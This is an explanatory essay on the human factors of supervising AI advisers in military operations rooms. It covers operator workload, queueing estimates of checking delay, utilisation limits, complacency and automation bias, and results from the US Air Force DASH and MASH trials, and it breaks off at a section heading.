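# Operator workload and task priorities when supervising an AI adviser alongside other duties

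## The operator's job with an AI adviser

An AI adviser is a computer system that classifies, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. That person, the operator, usually has other duties as well. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, examines how one person can handle the advice and the other duties at once. The question arose early in air defence. Before the Patriot missile system arrived in the early 1980s, a command computer called the AN/TSQ-73 Missile Minder recommended which unit should engage which threat, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe in *The Human Side of Automation*, a review for the US Army.

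In May 2021, the British navy tested two AI applications against live supersonic missiles on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off Scotland and Norway. According to the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021), Startle sends alerts and recommendations to the sailors who watch the air picture, the display of everything flying near the ship. Sycoiea evaluates the threats and advises on the best weapon for each. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* describes the trial as an operational experiment in which the applications worked alongside the ships' existing radar and combat management systems, so the crews could still compare the advice with those systems. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the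 US military wants software that can combine fragmentary sensor data quickly enough for operational decisions, because existing tools have trouble distinguishing closely spaced objects.

Suppose an AI in an operations room labels radar contacts and recommends a response to the dangerous ones. One operator reads the labels and also talks by radio to other ships and aircraft, keeps the log, applies the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may shoot) and authorises action. Real operations rooms spread this work over a team, but the team may shrink. Tate and Cooke, in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, their account of the UK's Intelligent Ship project, expect smaller crews to become possible as the technology matures. The people on watch may also be tired. Babick, a retired naval officer who now works for an AI company, describes destroyer crews who stand watch six hours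 on and six hours off for weeks in his opinion piece *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*.

### Checking, correcting and the work left to a person

Checking advice means comparing it with other evidence before accepting or rejecting it. If the AI has labelled a contact hostile, the operator can look at its speed, height and heading, see whether it answers an electronic identification query, and ask whether another ship's radar shows the same thing. Although some of this evidence is already on the screen, the operator may have to radio for other evidence and wait for a reply.

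When the evidence and the advice disagree, the operator corrects the advice by overriding the label or choosing another response, and then has to tell everyone who may already have acted on the wrong advice. If the adviser has failed altogether, the operator classifies the contacts by hand.

The remaining duties are human-only tasks, left to people because of ability, law or policy. These reasons differ in strength. Voice coordination stays with the operator mainly because of ability. Another crew's doubts about its own radar may never enter the combat system as data, but an operator who hears them can ask a question that no one planned for. Arguments based on ability go out of date quickly, though. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues treated solving problems without a ready-made rule as something only human operators could do, and software has since taken over much of it.

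Keeping the log is a matter of policy and is probably the easiest of these duties to hand over. Babick already wants shipboard AI to summarise logs and flag trends in them. System designers have sometimes given operators the log partly to keep them attentive when they are bored. Hawley and colleagues think this is a poor remedy, since people can write entries without thinking about what the entries mean.

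The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires the people who authorise, direct or operate weapons with autonomous functions to take appropriate care and to obey the rules of engagement, the weapon's safety rules, the law of war and any applicable treaty. An AI could sort contacts by the rules of engagement, but the people using it would still be responsible for complying with them.

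A person still authorises force chiefly because policy requires it. The same directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the requirement into law and define it in more detail. The draft calls for human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, a fail-safe route to manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. In Britain, Tate and Cooke attribute the continuing need for human decisions to both the limits of automation and government policy.

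Hawley and colleagues warn that when designers automate whatever they can, the operator is left with the remaining tasks, which may be too much work, too little, or a disconnected set with no logic the operator can follow. Disconnected tasks are a serious problem for an operator who has to check an AI's advice, because people judge whether advice is plausible from their own understanding of the situation, and a fragmented job makes that understanding hard to build.

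### What happens if the operator does nothing

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The term comes from Thomas Sheridan, who first worked on spacecraft so distant that signals took minutes or hours to arrive. Ground controllers could not steer in real time, so Sheridan proposed splitting control between them and an onboard computer. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define supervisory control as a human operator interacting intermittently with a computer, giving commands to a process and receiving feedback from it through that computer. Between interactions, an operator with other duties makes radio calls and can miss an error.

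Sheridan lists five functions for the supervisor: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. Checking an adviser is part of monitoring, and correcting it is intervening. The correction becomes teaching when the operator also changes the system's settings.

Supervisory control covers advisers as well as systems that act for themselves, and Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation helps to separate them. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it acts and ignores the operator. The middle of the scale is where most of the argument about human oversight takes place:

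- At level 4 the computer suggests one action.
- At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves.
- At level 6 it allows the operator a limited time to veto, and then acts.

An adviser goes no higher than level 5, where the computer acts only if the operator approves. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, has one mode within this limit and one beyond it. In its semi-automatic mode, which Cummings and colleagues call management by consent, an operator must approve a launch. In its automatic mode, which they call management by exception, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision.

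An adviser and a system that acts unless stopped may show the operator the same contact and the same recommendation. If the operator is busy on the radio, the adviser's recommendation is not carried out, and the typical accident is that a real missile gets through. A system that acts unless stopped will launch without anyone having checked the target, so its typical accident is shooting down a friendly aircraft. An adviser can also lead to this second kind of accident if the operator gets into the habit of approving whatever it recommends.

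US policy permits both arrangements. Directive 3000.09 does not require human approval for every shot. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review if they autonomously defend a base or a crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks and their targets are materiel. These conditions closely match those of a warship under missile attack. However, the Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance one that clearly indicates which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. An operator who has lost track of the mode cannot know what the system will do if they don't respond.

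### Task load, workload and performance

Task load, workload and performance can change separately during a watch, so describing the watch as "busy" is imprecise. Task load is the amount of work that arrives in a given time, which an outsider can count, for example, as contacts per minute or calls per hour. Workload is the demand that this work places on the operator's limited time and mental capacity. Twenty contacts may demand much less of an experienced operator than of a newcomer. Performance is how well the operator does the work, which researchers usually score by accuracy, reaction time and false alarms.

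Researchers use "low workload" and "high workload" loosely. Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2024), in *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, reviewed 19 studies that used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simulator in which a volunteer watches lights and scales, keeps a marker on target with a joystick, answers radio messages and manages fuel tanks. The median "low" setting was 3 events per minute and the median "high" setting was 23.5. But the low settings ran up to 17.2 events per minute and the high ones started at 9, so one laboratory's easy condition could be busier than another's hard one. When a study reports an effect of high workload, it helps to check what the participants had to do.

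Performance is an imperfect guide to workload, because operators can hold accuracy steady by trying harder until they have no effort left to add. Cummings and colleagues draw the usual curve, with performance best at moderate workload and worse at either end, but it is a sketch with no units on the workload axis. They stress that the point of overload is hard to predict, since it depends on the task, the level of automation, the tempo, and the operator's training and experience.

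Researchers therefore try to measure workload more directly. The most familiar tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success at the task. The researcher combines the ratings into a score. Operators normally fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so they can overlook two very demanding minutes in an otherwise quiet hour.

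A second method adds a signal, such as a tone or a light, and asks the operator to respond to it while doing the main job. Slow or missing responses suggest that the operator has little spare capacity. However, responding is itself a task and may disturb the work under study. Some of the experiments that Pontiggia and colleagues reviewed avoid this by using tones that need no response and recording the brain's reaction through electrodes on the scalp. With this approach, it is hard to find features of the recording that indicate workload consistently across different tasks.

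Eye and heart measures need no extra response from the operator either. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but they also react to light, which is a problem in a dark room with bright screens. The heart tends to beat faster and more evenly under mental load, but movement and fear affect it too. Cummings and colleagues considered the technology of the time unready to trigger changes in the level of automation in operational use, because bodily measures in general were so noisy and people differed so much from one another.

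### How often the adviser is wrong

How much checking an adviser needs depends partly on its errors. A single reliability figure, the share of all its outputs that are right, describes those errors poorly. In a hypothetical watch, 20 of 200 contacts are hostile, and the AI warns only about the contacts it judges hostile.

| | AI warns | AI gives no warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact is hostile | 18 | 2 | 20 |
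| Contact is not hostile | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

The AI is right about 189 of the 200 contacts (18 hostile and 171 harmless), a reliability of 94.5%. Its true positive rate, the share of hostile contacts that it warns about, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless contacts that it warns about, is 9 out of 180, or 5%.

The operator cannot learn from any of these numbers how far to trust a warning. Of the 27 warnings, 9 are false, or one in three. If only 2 of 200 contacts were hostile, the same AI would give on average 1.8 true warnings and 9.9 false ones. About 85% of its warnings would then be false, even though its reliability would rise slightly, to just under 95%. Most watches are like this, because most aircraft near a warship are not attacking it.

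The adviser's mistakes can lead to two kinds of operator error. In an error of omission, the operator misses what the AI missed, for example by relying on a warning that never comes and so not responding to a hostile contact. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by treating an airliner as a threat because the AI warned of it. (Psychologists also use these terms in attention tests without an adviser, where omission means missing a signal and commission means responding to the wrong one.) Both errors often stem from what Hawley and colleagues, following the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, call automation bias, in which people who rely on automated decisions can become less attentive to information that contradicts those decisions.

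The two kinds of error require very different amounts of checking. The operator has to examine 27 warnings to catch the 9 false ones in the table, but has to search the 173 contacts without a warning to catch the 2 missed attackers. At half a minute per check, the first job would take under 14 minutes and the second almost an hour and a half. Contacts also arrive unevenly. At the same rate, checking ten warnings that arrived within five minutes would take up all five minutes, and a raid that produces ten warnings will also bring urgent radio calls, questions about the rules of engagement and requests for permission to fire. Checking the adviser competes with these duties for the operator's time, most of all when a mistake would do the most harm.

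## How much time checking the AI takes

Whether one operator can check an adviser and still do everything else is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the AI makes 40 recommendations in an hour, and the operator spends 45 seconds checking each one. That takes 30 minutes. Radio calls, authorisations and other human-only tasks take another 20, so the operator is busy for 50 minutes of the 60. Engineers call the busy share of the available time utilisation. Here it is 0.83, or 83%:

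utilisation = (recommendations × time per check + time for human-only tasks) ÷ time available

The ten minutes the operator seems to have free are split into short gaps, because work arrives at uneven intervals. The operator may have nothing to do for two minutes and then get three recommendations during one radio call. Those recommendations have to wait while the aircraft they concern keep flying.

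### How long the advice waits

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of the delay. In its simplest model, where u is utilisation,

mean wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × mean job length

The wait is the time between a job arriving and the operator starting on it. When u is 0.83, u ÷ (1 − u) is 5. If the operator's jobs, including both checks and calls, last 45 seconds on average, the mean wait is five times that, or just under 4 minutes. With 48 recommendations instead of 40, checking takes 36 minutes, utilisation rises to 0.93, and the mean wait nearly triples to 14 job lengths, or ten and a half minutes. The share of jobs that wait more than ten minutes rises from about 9% to about 38%.

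The model assumes one operator who takes jobs one at a time in the order they arrive. Jobs arrive at random and independently, and many are short while a few are long. The formula also assumes the queue has run long enough to settle down, which takes many hours at 93% utilisation, so an operator who starts the hour with no backlog will have shorter delays than the formula predicts. Delays will probably be longer during a raid, since attackers try to arrive together. If urgent jobs jump the queue, routine ones wait longer. The exact minutes therefore matter less than how steeply the delay climbs as utilisation approaches 100%.

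*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes a simulation for forecasting workload, in which one operator works through a queue of tasks from several unmanned vehicles. Workload affects how efficiently the operator attends to tasks, and so how long each task takes. The simple formula leaves out this feedback from workload to task time.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies queueing theory to the cases that agents refer to a person. It compares the mean wait for a response with the time in which someone could still undo the action without extra cost. If the wait is longer, the referral comes too late to be useful, even though a person is formally in the loop. Designers therefore need to know how many people will be available to answer when they decide which cases the AI should refer.

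How long tasks wait depends on the spread of job lengths as well as the average. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that can do tasks by hand or review AI drafts, and shows that AI can reduce the average human time per task while making tasks wait longer. Most drafts need a quick look, but a few need a long correction, and those delay every task behind them. For example, suppose 40 tasks an hour each take exactly 60 seconds by hand, and the mean wait is 60 seconds. With AI help, nine tasks in ten take 20 seconds, and the tenth takes five minutes because the advice is wrong. The average time per task falls to 48 seconds, but the mean wait rises to about 111 seconds. The wait rises because it depends on the average of the squared job lengths, so one five-minute job counts as much as 225 jobs of 20 seconds.

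Radioing another ship to sort out a wrong label is one of these five-minute jobs. An estimate of checking time based only on cases where the AI was right will be too low.

### What gives way

An operator who is falling behind can check faster, check less or put off other duties. Any of these brings the hour with 48 recommendations back under control:

| What the operator does | Checking | Human-only tasks | Utilisation | Mean wait |
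|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 48 for 45 seconds each | 36 min | 20 min | 0.93 | 10.5 min |
| Checks all 48 for 30 seconds each | 24 min | 20 min | 0.73 | under 2 min |
| Checks only 24, for 45 seconds each | 18 min | 20 min | 0.63 | under 2 min |
| Checks all 48 and puts off 8 minutes of other duties | 36 min | 12 min | 0.80 | 3 min |

In the second and third rows, the operator kept delays down by checking the AI less, but a manager who looked only at delays would be pleased with the results.

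*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about governing AI output where mistakes are very costly, expresses the budget as a condition that the number of outputs times the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. It cites evidence that when promotions leave patent examiners fewer hours per application, the examiners search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. Examiners have hours for each review and operators have seconds, so we can infer little about an operations room from the size of the effect. The direction is more useful, because an operator who also leaned towards approval when hurried would make more errors of commission.

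People also skip checks altogether. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described varying how closely they checked AI tools according to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. They did some of this deliberately, but they didn't always notice when their checking slipped. One participant started checking properly again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Participants also described staying active in an exchange with an AI without really thinking about its content, so a log of clicks and approvals is weak evidence that anyone checked the AI's output. These are self-reports of everyday AI use, and military operators have orders and training that the participants lack.

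*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI activity that the people supervising it can't keep up with. Repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

An operator who shortens checks in a rush may be tired or careless, but may also be making a reasonable trade-off between checking closely and delaying other work. At 93% utilisation, about 13 jobs are waiting on average, so spending ten extra seconds on one check delays each of them by ten seconds. *Queue & AI* makes the general point that review competes with everything else that is waiting, so looking closely at any one draft delays more work when the queue is congested.

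The operator's other duties include voice calls with other crews, which provide some of the evidence for checking the AI's recommendations. If the operator delays those calls to keep up with the recommendations, the checks get worse.

### The 70% ceiling

Engineers often put the limit on utilisation at about 70%. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies found significantly worse performance above this level. In the example, a 70% limit would allow 29 recommendations an hour instead of 40.

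*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the figure to a 1978 air traffic control study by Schmidt. Schmidt used a queueing model and found that the average delay grew rapidly as utilisation rose from 0.65 to 0.75. This finding is about delay, which has no natural threshold in that range. In the simple queue above, the mean wait rises from 1.9 to 3 job lengths over the same range and then keeps climbing. Whether 3 job lengths is too long depends on how long the jobs can safely wait.

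The other support comes from simulated missile and drone control. Cummings and Guerlain found in 2007 that operators who redirected cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70%, and a 2010 study of several unmanned aircraft found the same. In an earlier account of the missile work, Cummings and colleagues report that performance fell when operators controlled 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12, at both low and high tempo. This is better evidence than Schmidt's because it measures how well people performed. But one researcher led both studies, and the tasks were similar.

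Lee and colleagues found no threshold in their own experiment. The 28 participants, recruited from the University of Pittsburgh, had no experience of air traffic control. They set the speed of incoming aircraft to avoid collisions, working in bursts separated by breaks of 8 to 30 seconds. Utilisation, counted from the start of each break, ranged from about 33% to 90%. The share of decisions that led to a collision rose linearly with utilisation, from about 30% at half utilisation to 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. Errors did not build up from one burst to the next.

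The experiment does not refute the 70% ceiling. Utilisation rose only because participants had been working longer since their last break, which differs from a watch with a steadily heavier load. Participants also made mistakes on almost a third of decisions even when they were less busy, an error rate no air traffic service would accept. A 70% limit is a sensible planning rule because it leaves slack for tasks that arrive close together or take a long time, but there is little evidence that human performance drops suddenly at that point.

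### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a related estimate, called fan-out, of how many machines one person can supervise:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring it back up. A drone that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10.

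Each such drone takes a tenth of the operator's time, so ten of them bring utilisation to 100%. The formula works only if every drone needs help just as the operator becomes free, and if the operator has nothing else to do. If human-only tasks take a third of the operator's time and utilisation must stay below 70%, the operator can supervise at most three drones.

Cummings and Mitchell argue that the formula leaves out waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add both to the interaction time:

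fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the drone in the example goes from a fan-out of 10 to a fan-out of 4.

The researchers measured the waits with 12 participants, most of them serving officers or reserve officer trainees. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences while also answering questions from a simulated superior. They each did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Interactions averaged about 82 seconds and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits because the operator had not noticed the problem averaged 264 seconds, and made up 63% of all the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including these waits reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The reduction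 was 36% even with the version that armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it.

The unnoticed waits are a problem for the idea of a time budget, because an operator with spare minutes does not necessarily spend them on the right thing. Cummings and Mitchell counted these waits only when the operator was not working on anything else, so utilisation was low when a drone needed help. The software relied mostly on mouse clicks to judge whether the operator was working, and it may have mistaken some silent thinking for inattention.

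One version of the software also advised participants on their workload by highlighting coming periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommending that they move a target time to spread the work. Participants with this version took on the extra task of perfecting the schedule and became fixated on it. They lost track of the drones, and in the harder session they could not effectively control all four. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The loss of capacity was calculated from the measured waits, and participants were tested only with four drones.

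The same problem arises when AI agents do office work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who delegates several tasks, each to a separate agent, and is only occasionally available to answer questions. While waiting, an agent can work on the parts of its task that do not depend on the answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. Waiting does little harm while such work remains. When an unidentified aircraft is closing on a ship, much less useful work can be done while a question is pending.

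### The DASH and MASH experiments

The most relevant recent trials are three US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), held in 2025, and a combined one, MASH, held in May 2026. In each two-week event, software teams in Las Vegas built AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post, and tested the tools in simulated combat. Almost all public information about the results comes from official articles and interviews with the people who run the programme.

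Each DASH covered one kind of decision. In DASH 1 the tools recommended actions that were possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. In DASH 2 they chose the best available weapon for a target, and in DASH 3 they produced full courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. MASH combined all three kinds of decision. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), each MASH simulation linked three tools from different teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

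Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official Air Force article, that the battle managers in DASH 1 worked first without the tools and then with them, on similar but not identical scenarios. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice, but practice is unlikely to explain much of the sevenfold drop in average decision time that the Air Force reported. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

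The speed figures for the next two experiments cover only the time the AI took to generate an answer, not the time a person needs to check it. DASH 2's tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that DASH 3's tools generated courses of action in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people.

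Checking the AI could take considerable time because the tools produce so many options. In DASH 2 they generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, and two vendors each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at 45 seconds each would take 75 hours, so no operator would check them all. Checking only the top-ranked option for each problem would take about 15 minutes, but the operator would be relying on the AI's ranking to rule out the other 299 or so options for each problem.

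The quality of the AI's output was good and seems to have improved over the year. In DASH 2, its accuracy was on par with people's, and one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to over 90%. In DASH 3, 97% of the courses of action from the best tools were viable and tactically valid, against 48% for people. This compares the best tools with typical human performance, but the gap is very large. At that rate, an operator would have to examine about 33 plans to find one bad one. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so a person still had to finish them.

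The Air Force has published almost nothing on workload. Its 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data in DASH 2, but the official account gives no figures. After MASH, the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing and that the first trends showed faster decisions and more viable options. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's account of a further DASH, reports the view of the laboratory's lead, Elizabeth Frost, that pairing people and software well leaves operators with more spare mental capacity. It gives no numbers to support this, although a photograph Henley took at the event in July 2026 shows researchers analysing operator workload data.

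### Whether the saved time stays free

Frost's statement is the official interpretation of these experiments, and Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, similarly expected AI to free time for "the human aspects of warfare". The most specific evidence on how operators used the time comes from MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and completed five or six in that time with the tool.

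This is a large gain in output, but it is one officer's recollection and does not show that anyone had more free time. If a tasking takes 10 minutes instead of 55, utilisation falls by more than four fifths if the team still does one an hour, but stays about the same if it does five or six. Sochia was taking part in an experiment that rewarded output, so the team probably did more than one.

More decisions also bring more work that only the operator can do. If each tasking needs three minutes of voice coordination and authorisation that the AI does not shorten, this work takes 3 minutes an hour for one tasking and 18 minutes for six. When a faster AI leads to more taskings, this work therefore fills a larger share of the operator's hour.

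Officers in the programme describe higher output as a goal. After DASH 2, Ohlund said the tools would let commanders execute several kill chains at once (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, said that "the number of decisions available is great" and that they come faster and faster.

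Whether the time saved fills up with new work probably depends on who sets the pace. A team that plans attacks can always take on another target, so faster advice is likely to lead to more decisions. A ship's crew under attack faces however many missiles the enemy has fired, and an AI that sorts them faster does not add to them. The official reading is more plausible for the crew, provided that the adviser does not give the operator extra options to compare. If a crew needs 19 minutes to plan a response by hand and the AI needs one, reviewing three options for six minutes each uses up the whole saving.

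Automation may also reduce the workload of someone other than the person who most needs the help. In Stevenson's study of vehicle crews, automation significantly reduced the driver's workload, but the lookout's workload, which was higher overall, stayed the same. A team's average workload could therefore fall while the person who checks the AI remains as busy as before.

The Air Force could settle much of this with the kind of data it already collects. It would need to give battle managers the same number of problems with and without the tools, then increase that number, and publish each operator's utilisation, workload and time per check in both conditions.

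## Noticing the AI's errors while other work competes

Some of the AI's errors will go unnoticed even if faster advice leaves the operator with spare time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in clear weather after its crew, preoccupied with a cockpit light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly losing height.

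An operator can miss an AI adviser's error in much the same way. When the adviser is nearly always right, most checks find nothing, so each one seems of little use. As other duties build up, checking takes time that they need, and the operator may accept a wrong label without looking at the contact's speed or height.

### When a check is worth the time

A check is worth making if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × loss if the error stands > cost of the check to other work

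Suppose an experimenter scores a simulated watch in points. A participant loses 100 points each time they accept wrong advice. Checking the advice reveals four out of five errors, but the participant neglects a tracking task during each check and loses 3 points if tracking is easy or 10 if it is hard.

| Adviser's reliability | Expected gain from a check | Easy tracking (cost 3) | Hard tracking (cost 10) |
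|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 points | Check | Check |
| 90% | 8 points | Check | Don't check |
| 99% | 0.8 points | Don't check | Don't check |

When the adviser is 90% reliable, the participant should check its advice during easy tracking and stop when tracking becomes hard, even though the adviser is wrong just as often. A drop in checking under load therefore doesn't prove carelessness. If accepting wrong advice lost 1,000 points, the expected gains from checking would be ten times larger, and checking the 90% reliable adviser would be worthwhile even during hard tracking.

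On a warship, a missed missile is far worse than a late log entry, so an operator should rarely skip checking the AI's advice to update the log. Choosing between a check and a radio call is harder because the call may also concern a threat.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. Their participants, who were not pilots, worked on a flight simulation that involved keeping a marker on target, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. In one condition, they did the first two tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed and take over. In another, they only supervised the automation.

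Gouraud and colleagues report that participants detected over 70% of the engine faults when they monitored the engines by hand. The rate fell substantially when the automation did the monitoring and participants also had the other two tasks. It did not fall when supervising the automation was their only task, so they were evidently able to spot the failures.

The experimenters also varied the automation's reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019) reports that participants with several tasks were most complacent when reliability was high and constant, while reliability made no difference for those with a single task. People probably keep checking automation when its failure rate keeps changing, but turn their attention to other work when its success rate is consistently high.

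Making automation less reliable does not solve the problem of missed failures, though. In one study that Merritt and colleagues cite, people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

The single-task result does not show that an operator with nothing else to do will monitor well for a whole watch. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to an airport and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. With more automation and no need to interact with the system, the pilots were more likely to think about unrelated matters when they could have been planning the rest of the flight.

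### Carelessness or a sensible use of time

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review treats complacency as a matter of how operators divide their attention. As Merritt and colleagues summarise it, complacency requires that a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some standard demands and performs worse as a result. It appears mainly when manual and automated tasks compete, because operators favour the manual ones. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that this may be rational, particularly when the automation is highly reliable.

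Researchers disagree about how to judge whether an operator is complacent. Some infer complacency only when the operator has missed an error. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, since it defines complacency partly by the missed errors it is supposed to explain. It is also unfair to some operators, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss errors that fall between checks. Other researchers prefer to compare the operator's rate of checking with an optimal rate, which requires them to quantify the stakes and how much other work suffers when the operator looks away from it.

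Researchers could test whether operators who miss the adviser's errors are complacent or are using limited time sensibly by calculating beforehand how much they should check. Participants would be told the adviser's reliability and the points at stake, and an eye tracker would record how often they looked at the evidence before accepting advice. With the 90% reliable adviser and the hard tracking task, they should rarely check when accepting an error loses 100 points and should check nearly everything when it loses 1,000. Participants who make this change are using their time sensibly, even if they miss an error at the lower stakes. Those who still rarely check at the higher stakes are complacent. A second group would have to discover the adviser's reliability for themselves. If only that group checked too little, the likely cause would be a wrong estimate of the reliability, which better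 information could correct.

The experiment should count glances and also ask participants now and then what the evidence showed, because people can apparently look at a gauge without comparing it with anything. Merritt and colleagues report that attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, where looking at it takes less effort, did not work.

Results so far fit the sensible-use explanation better when operators are busy than when they are idle. In the 1993 experiment, detection was worse only when participants had other work, as expected if checking takes time from other tasks. But operators were also inattentive when checking would have taken almost no time from other work. Casner and Schooler's pilots let their minds wander when they had little else to do, and most of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured in their drone simulation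 came from problems that participants had failed to notice while doing nothing else.

### When the other work is harder or matters more

Telling people how to prioritise their tasks can affect their monitoring at least as much as the difficulty of their other work. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, analysed data from 34 students who did three tasks from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at once: tracking, fuel management and responding to an alarm that warned of engine faults. In each 20-minute block, the alarm gave 28 true warnings and 12 false ones, and it never missed a fault. Students had to check the gauges after every warning because only the true ones required them to correct a gauge.

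Every student did one block with easy tracking and one with hard tracking, in which the target needed more frequent correction. The researchers also set each student a tracking goal based on their error in practice. Half the students, the tracking-priority group, had to track better than they had in practice. The equal-priority group could track worse, which left more attention for the other tasks.

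| | Easy tracking | Hard tracking | Equal priority | Tracking priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges and alarm | 13% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Time to respond to a true warning | 2.8 s | 3.3 s | 2.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Errors on true warnings | 6% | 9% | 3% | 11% |

Harder tracking made the students slower and less accurate, but the priority instruction made a larger difference on all three measures. The comparison between instructions is less precise because each instruction went to a different group of 17 students, and a more extreme tracking task might have had a larger effect. Still, the results suggest that commanders who tell an operator what matters most also affect how well the operator checks the AI, perhaps without meaning to.

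The instruction also changed how load affected trust. After each block, students rated how well the alarm helped them perform, on a scale from 5 to 60. In the equal-priority group, the average rating fell from 45.5 with easy tracking to 40.4 with hard tracking, although the alarm was equally reliable in both blocks. In the tracking-priority group, it was 42.8 in both. The researchers had predicted the opposite pattern. After seeing the results, they suggested that students who concentrated on tracking had too little attention left to observe the alarm properly.

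Steady trust may be a poor sign of good monitoring, because the group whose trust held steady responded more slowly and made more errors. The trust result depends on the questionnaire, since a second, widely used trust scale showed no clear effect of load or priority.

Telling operators that a task matters less can lead them to drop it. In *Resource Allocation Strategies in Multitasking after Switch in Task Priorities*, 20 participants took a French pilot selection test with four simultaneous tasks, two of which were labelled low priority in the instructions. Performance varied widely, and some participants appeared to have abandoned one of the low-priority tasks. If operators are told that checking the AI is low priority, some may stop doing it when they are busy.

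The kind of competing work also matters. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed eye movements from a similar experiment in which students answered radio messages instead of managing fuel. They measured gaze entropy, which is higher when glances spread more widely and unpredictably across the screen. Harder tracking made the students' gaze more concentrated and predictable, but increasing the radio messages from 4 to 16 in a 20-minute trial made it more varied. The researchers think that students who expected interruptions scanned all the tasks more broadly. Radio calls may therefore narrow an operator's gaze less than a task that needs constant steering. However, an operator who looks around more may still not look at the evidence behind the AI's advice.

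### Differences between operators

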